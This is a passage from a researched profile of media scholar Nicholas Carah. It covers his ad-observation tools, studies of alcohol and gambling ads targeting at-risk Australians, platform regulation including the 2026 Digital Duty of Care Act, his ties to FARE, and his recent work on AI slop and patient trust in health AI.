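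The volunteers were not typical of Australians either. Many joined after the public broadcaster, the ABC, covered the project before the 2022 election, and like the ABC's online audience they tended to be older, university-educated and left-leaning. Compared with Facebook's Australian users, men over 55 were over-represented and women under 45 were under-represented. No volunteers were under 18. The plugin also worked only on Facebook, and only on desktop and laptop computers, so it missed everything people saw on their phones.

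For the alcohol strand, Carah and Hayden searched the database for 263 producers and retailers. They found 2,624 different ads, which volunteers had seen 7,568 times between December 2021 and December 2022, about 1% of all the sightings collected in that time. This figure leaves out bars and clubs, as well as many small wineries and distillers, and because the volunteers varied so much, some may have seen far more alcohol ads than the average suggests. Still, it suggests that alcohol made up a small part of the advertising these mostly older volunteers saw on Facebook on their computers, which the large total from the Ad Library could not have shown.

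Nickels also says the project found that alcohol companies use platforms' algorithms to target high-risk drinkers more often. The personal details that Angus and colleagues describe do not include how much people drank, so this claim seems to come from the smaller studies, such as the one with young Victorians, rather than from the hundreds of thousands of ads.

### Collecting ads from phones

The team next built an Android app, the Mobile Observation of Advertising Toolkit (MOAT). In *Computational Infrastructures for the Collection and Study of Digital Platform-Based Political Advertising*, Angus, Gruzd and Mai (2026) present it alongside the plugin and describe it as a privacy-aware way to donate data from a phone. The app takes screenshots of ads as they appear in a person's Facebook, Instagram and TikTok feeds. It ignores posts from friends and other ordinary content, according to a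 snurb.info account of a 2025 talk by Angus.

The app fills the plugin's most serious gap, because people see practically all Instagram and TikTok ads on phones. It also reads what is on the screen, so disguised code on Facebook's web pages should be less of an obstacle. The researchers can recruit the groups they want to study instead of relying on whoever hears about the project. Before the 2025 federal election they recruited people in key electorates and collected more than 22,000 ads, according to ADM+S's *2025 Australian Election Advertising on Social Media*. iPhone users still cannot take part, and participants must be willing to let researchers collect ads from their phones.

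Researchers first tried the method in 2024 on people who had experienced harm from alcohol or gambling or were at risk of it. FARE and VicHealth paid for the study, and Giselle Newton of the University of Queensland led it. The University of Queensland's *Facebook ads targeting people at risk of harm under scrutiny* (2024) reports that eleven people took part and that the app collected their ads for one week. The published results cover ten people, probably because one did not share their Facebook data. FARE's *Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians most at risk* refers to "the ten people who provided their data". In interviews, participants also helped interpret the ads they had received.

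In *How Alcohol and Gambling Companies Target People Most at Risk*, Hayden, Newton and colleagues (2024) report that Facebook had assigned the ten people 89 different interests related to alcohol or gambling. In all, 201 alcohol companies and 63 gambling companies had uploaded data about them. The alcohol companies included 123 that had uploaded data about a woman who was trying to cut down on high-risk drinking, and a quarter of the ads the app captured from her Facebook feed were for alcohol. For a man who had been trying for a year to gamble less, almost two thirds of the ads were for gambling, and he often saw 15 or more in a row.

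Ten people are enough to show that this can happen, but not how common it is among people trying to drink or gamble less. Averages are a poor guide to harm, since a feed like this man's would barely affect the totals for a large group. The study also had no comparison group, such as people who drank as much but did not want to stop, so it cannot show whether people at risk saw more ads than anyone else with the same past purchases and browsing would have seen.

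FARE's chief executive, Caterina Giorgi, went further and said that the companies "deliberately prey on" the people most susceptible to harm. The lists do not establish that, because they show that a company uploaded data about someone, but not what the data were or whether the company knew that the person was trying to stop. A retailer that uploads all its customers will include its heaviest drinkers without singling them out. Those customers may then see more ads because they are the most likely to buy, even if nobody at the company or Facebook chose to target people with a drinking problem.

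## Textbook, policy work and recent writing on AI

Carah has also written a textbook, *Media and Society*, which introduces students to the ideas about media and power behind his advertising research. He wrote the first version, subtitled *production, content and participation* (2015), with Eric Louw, a University of Queensland scholar of media and politics. He wrote the second edition (2021) alone and changed the subtitle to *Power, Platforms, & Participation*.

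In the introduction to that edition, Carah asks how people make meaning and how some of them gain and keep power. He then asks how platforms organise meaning-making, participation and data-processing, the question behind his studies of Facebook and Instagram. The first chapter covers basics such as what media are and who has the power to influence meaning. Early in the book, he also asks what part professional communicators play in the exercise of power, a career many media students hope to enter.

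The third edition of *Media and Society* (Carah, Ahn and Dobson, 2025) covers a wider range of topics. Sungyong Ahn teaches at the University of Queensland, and Amy Dobson had worked with Carah on young women's images on social media. According to Mighty Ape's listing, the new material covers platforms outside Silicon Valley, creator cultures, the part media play in forming identities, and the role of automation in media industries. Automation includes generative AI, but also the software that ranks posts and places ads, which Carah had studied for a decade.

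Carah edited *Digital Intimate Publics and Social Media* (2018), a collection on friendship, identity and personal life online, with Dobson and Brady Robards. The American theorist Lauren Berlant used the term "intimate public" for strangers who feel connected by what they take to be a shared experience. The editors' opening chapter is about "public lives on private platforms". People can find support and company on a service whose owner makes money from watching them.

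*Conflict in My Outlook* (2022) focuses more on art. Carah edited it with the curators Anna Briers and Holly Arden, and it grew out of exhibitions about the internet at the University of Queensland's art museum. Carah and Arden called their introduction "Cloud, breath, bling, exhaust".

### Live music and late-night drinking

In 2016 the Queensland government tried to reduce violence by making venues stop serving alcohol earlier, at 2am in most places and 3am in designated nightlife districts. Musicians and venue owners worried about losing late-night trade. Carah joined a large team, led by Peter Miller of Deakin University, that evaluated the policy. The team published its papers in *Drug and Alcohol Review* in 2021. The University of Queensland list includes separate studies of live performances in Fortitude Valley, Brisbane's main nightlife district, and of nightlife and business trade.

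Carah also led a study of how the owners and managers of original live music venues dealt with "cultural, commercial and regulatory forces". The title places the venues in "hyper-commercialised nightlife precincts", so the drinking laws were only one of the pressures on them. The policy's effect on music is therefore hard to isolate, since a venue might put on fewer bands because it has to close the bar earlier, its rent has gone up or a nightclub next door makes more money.

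### Regulating platforms and their data

Carah and Brodmerkel argued again in a 2022 chapter, "Regulating platforms' algorithmic brand culture", that regulation should cover more than the content of ads. The chapter appeared in a book on internet governance edited by Terry Flew and Fiona Martin. They call alcohol marketing "the instructive case", which they knew first-hand from their 2012 complaint.

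One advantage of content rules is that anyone can look at an ad and complain about it. A rule about an algorithm would affect every business that advertises on the platform, even those that sell nothing harmful. But content rules do little to stop a heavy drinker from seeing the same inoffensive beer ad fifteen times in a night.

On 31 May 2023, ten crossbench members of parliament asked the government to use its reform of the Privacy Act to restrict the marketing of harmful products. Nickels (2023) reported in *Research informs government debate on targeted advertising of harmful products* that Carah said the MPs represented widespread community concern about the use of data to target children and vulnerable people. His comments supported the MPs' aim but did not propose a particular rule.

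An outright ban on using such data could backfire. Meta needs to know people's ages to keep alcohol ads away from minors, and a gambling company could use a list of customers who have asked for help to exclude them from its campaigns. A more careful law could allow protective uses and prohibit the rest.

Carah also co-wrote "Beyond banning: Our digital world must be made safer for young people", a 2025 article in the *Health Promotion Journal of Australia*, with Sandro Demaio, Louise Holly, Ilona Kickbusch and Carmel Williams. Australia had recently legislated to keep children under 16 off major social media services, and the article's title calls for more than a ban. Witnesses to a Senate inquiry made a similar case, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*. They said that the age limit missed some platforms and some kinds of harm,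 and that a legal duty of care could address algorithms and addictive design for users of all ages.

The best argument for an age limit is that it does not depend on companies redesigning their products well. Parents and regulators can understand it, and it can take effect on a fixed date, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to make Instagram safe for a 14-year-old. But an age limit does not protect the 16- and 17-year-olds who sent Carah and his colleagues screenshots of alcohol ads. Australia has since adopted both approaches.

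### The Digital Duty of Care Act

The government's second measure was a digital duty of care, which requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The government released a draft bill in 2026 and invited public responses of up to five pages by 22 September, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Exposure Draft—Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*. The ADM+S Centre lists Carah as the fourth author of its joint submission to the department, after Christine Parker, Daniel Angus and Jean Burgess.

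The ADM+S Centre had already made its case publicly in a June policy brief with the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics at the University of Melbourne. *Digital duty of care for online safety and platform accountability in Australia* (2026) describes two models. The first would require platforms to assess and reduce the risks that come from the design and use of their services. The more ambitious second model would require them to create a safe, inclusive and healthy environment over the long term. The brief also calls for the law to cover discrimination, inequality and barriers to information, as well as abuse and violent material.

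Its most practical proposal is a national platform observatory, which would track how algorithms target and select content for Australians and collect evidence on whether platforms comply with the law. The University of Queensland (2026) published an article in July that explains why this might be necessary. Independent ratings agencies used to measure broadcast audiences, and anyone could check a claim about a program by watching it. Platforms now sell the ads, choose who sees them, control the data and report on their own performance.

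This reasoning follows from the difficulties Carah and his colleagues had in studying dark ads. They also have an interest in the outcome, because researchers like them would probably help to run a new observatory or use its data. In 2023 ADM+S had proposed a national facility for collecting social media data, and Carah is deputy director of the Australian Internet Observatory. Privacy is another difficulty, because a record of what people see online can reveal their health, politics or debts. The earlier projects relied on volunteers, and a permanent national body would have to decide whether to do the same.

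Most opposition to the bill was about free speech. The Liberal Party and its coalition partner said the draft gave politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech and left too much to the communications minister, according to the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*. The US ambassador, David Brat, said vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech, ABC News reported in *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

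These objections are weak against an observatory, which would gather evidence without removing any content. They are stronger against the brief's broader proposals. Reasonable people could agree on whether a platform had ignored death threats but disagree on whether it was inclusive or healthy, and a company facing a heavy fine might remove any content it had doubts about.

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, had the maximum penalty raised from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that platforms must write a risk assessment every year and let users opt out of algorithmic feeds.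 A regulator without independent data would have to judge those assessments largely on the companies' own evidence.

### Carah's role at FARE

Carah is a director and deputy chair of FARE, which has funded some of his research. His University of Queensland profile lists the board role, along with FARE grants for the Facebook research in 2013 and the study of people at risk of harm in 2024. It does not give the date he joined the board, so it is unclear whether he was a director when FARE awarded either grant. FARE has also published reports he co-wrote, including one in 2022 on the transparency of digital advertising and one in 2025, with two research institutions, on the online sale and delivery of alcohol.

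Carah helps to govern FARE, which benefits when research shows that alcohol marketing is a problem. That does not make the research wrong, and much of it is based on ads and posts that other people could count again. The connection matters more when someone has to choose which figure to publicise, as FARE did when it chose the figure on minors from the Victorian study.

News coverage can also make the evidence look more independent than it is. In the 2023 article that quoted Carah on targeted advertising, Nickels credited FARE with discovering dozens of code breaches on alcohol brands' Facebook pages. This closely matches the 2015 study that Carah co-wrote with FARE funding, but the article does not mention his involvement.

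Like FARE, Hello Sunday Morning has funded research close to its own interests, giving Carah grants in 2011 and 2015.

### AI-generated content and AI in health care

Carah's recent work on AI deals with media and health care, and he does not appear to have published a position on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

*The Slop* (Arvidsson, Brown and Carah, 2026) is about the cheaply produced AI-generated text, pictures and video that many people call "slop". The seven-page article appeared in *Consumption Markets & Culture*, which had earlier published Carah's study of musicians and affective labour. Adam Arvidsson is a sociologist at the University of Naples Federico II known for arguing that consumers' activity creates much of a brand's value. Maria Gemma Brown had previously worked with Carah on research about Instagram.

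AI slop does not fit easily into Carah's account of algorithmic brand culture, in which platforms depended on people to go to festivals, pose for pictures and post them. Software can now produce an endless supply of pictures without those people, although platforms still need people to look at the pictures and respond. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Slop Matters* that dismissing slop as pollution overlooks its social function, since people collectively want more content than humans can supply.

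In the health care study, *Comfort, trust and benefit*, Plage, Duong and colleagues (2026) asked what would make people comfortable with hospitals using their records to train AI and then using that AI in their care. Carah was the last of eight authors. They wanted to know how AI could gain a "social licence", by which they meant that patients both trust it and expect to benefit from it.

In September 2025, 34 people attended one of two three-hour workshops in Brisbane. All had received health care in Queensland in the previous two years, and about a third had a disability. They imagined themselves as patients in two stories, each in two parts, and placed tokens on a grid to rate their trust and the likely benefit from 0 to 7. They then discussed their reasons in small groups.

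| What the patient learns | Most common ratings |
|---|---|
| A hospital is training AI on diabetes patients' data, with names removed | Trust 6, benefit 6 |
| A year later, a helpful diabetes app turns out to run on that AI and to use data on diet, family history and social background | Scattered, with more low ratings for both |
| On arrival with a serious lung infection, the patient hears that the hospital is training AI on all patients' data | Trust 4 to 6, benefit 3 to 5 |
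| Two years later, the patient finds out that AI produced a successful treatment plan and that a private company is now involved | Benefit 6 to 7, trust mixed |

The last result is the most interesting, because people could see a large benefit in fast treatment without trusting the arrangement behind it. Most participants thought hospitals would inevitably use AI, and some compared it to a child who would make mistakes and learn. One said that giving data was "like donating your organs". Others feared that private companies would put profit first or sell records to insurers. Many wanted clinicians to stay in charge, and one pointed out that a computer cannot sign a Hippocratic Oath.

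The ratings cannot show what caused the changes in trust, because the second part of each story changed several things at once, including the care, the use of data and what the patient knew about it. Plage and colleagues say that participants reacted strongly to uses of data beyond what the patients had agreed to, but in the printed stories the staff only tell the patients about the training and never ask for their agreement. The study had 34 volunteers, all living in Brisbane, so it is useful for identifying people's concerns but much less useful for estimating how common those concerns are.

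Plage and colleagues recommend spending any time that AI saves on improving human care, treating health data as a public good and involving communities in decisions. They also recommend "observability", a term from Carah's advertising research, but use it differently. In the advertising research, outsiders collect their own evidence because they cannot rely on the platform's account. In Plage and colleagues' proposal, a health service would explain what data it uses, who uses them and why. Patients would know more than they do now, but they would still have to rely on the health service's own account.

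The study also started from the question of how to build acceptance. It was prepared for the university's Queensland Digital Health Centre and partly funded by a project to set up clinical trials of AI. Facilitators asked participants what would make them more comfortable, which is harder to answer for someone who would rather the hospital did not use AI at all. One participant wanted to be able to opt in or out of sharing particular details. The four recommendations would give communities a say in which AI projects come first, but do not include a right for individual patients to refuse.
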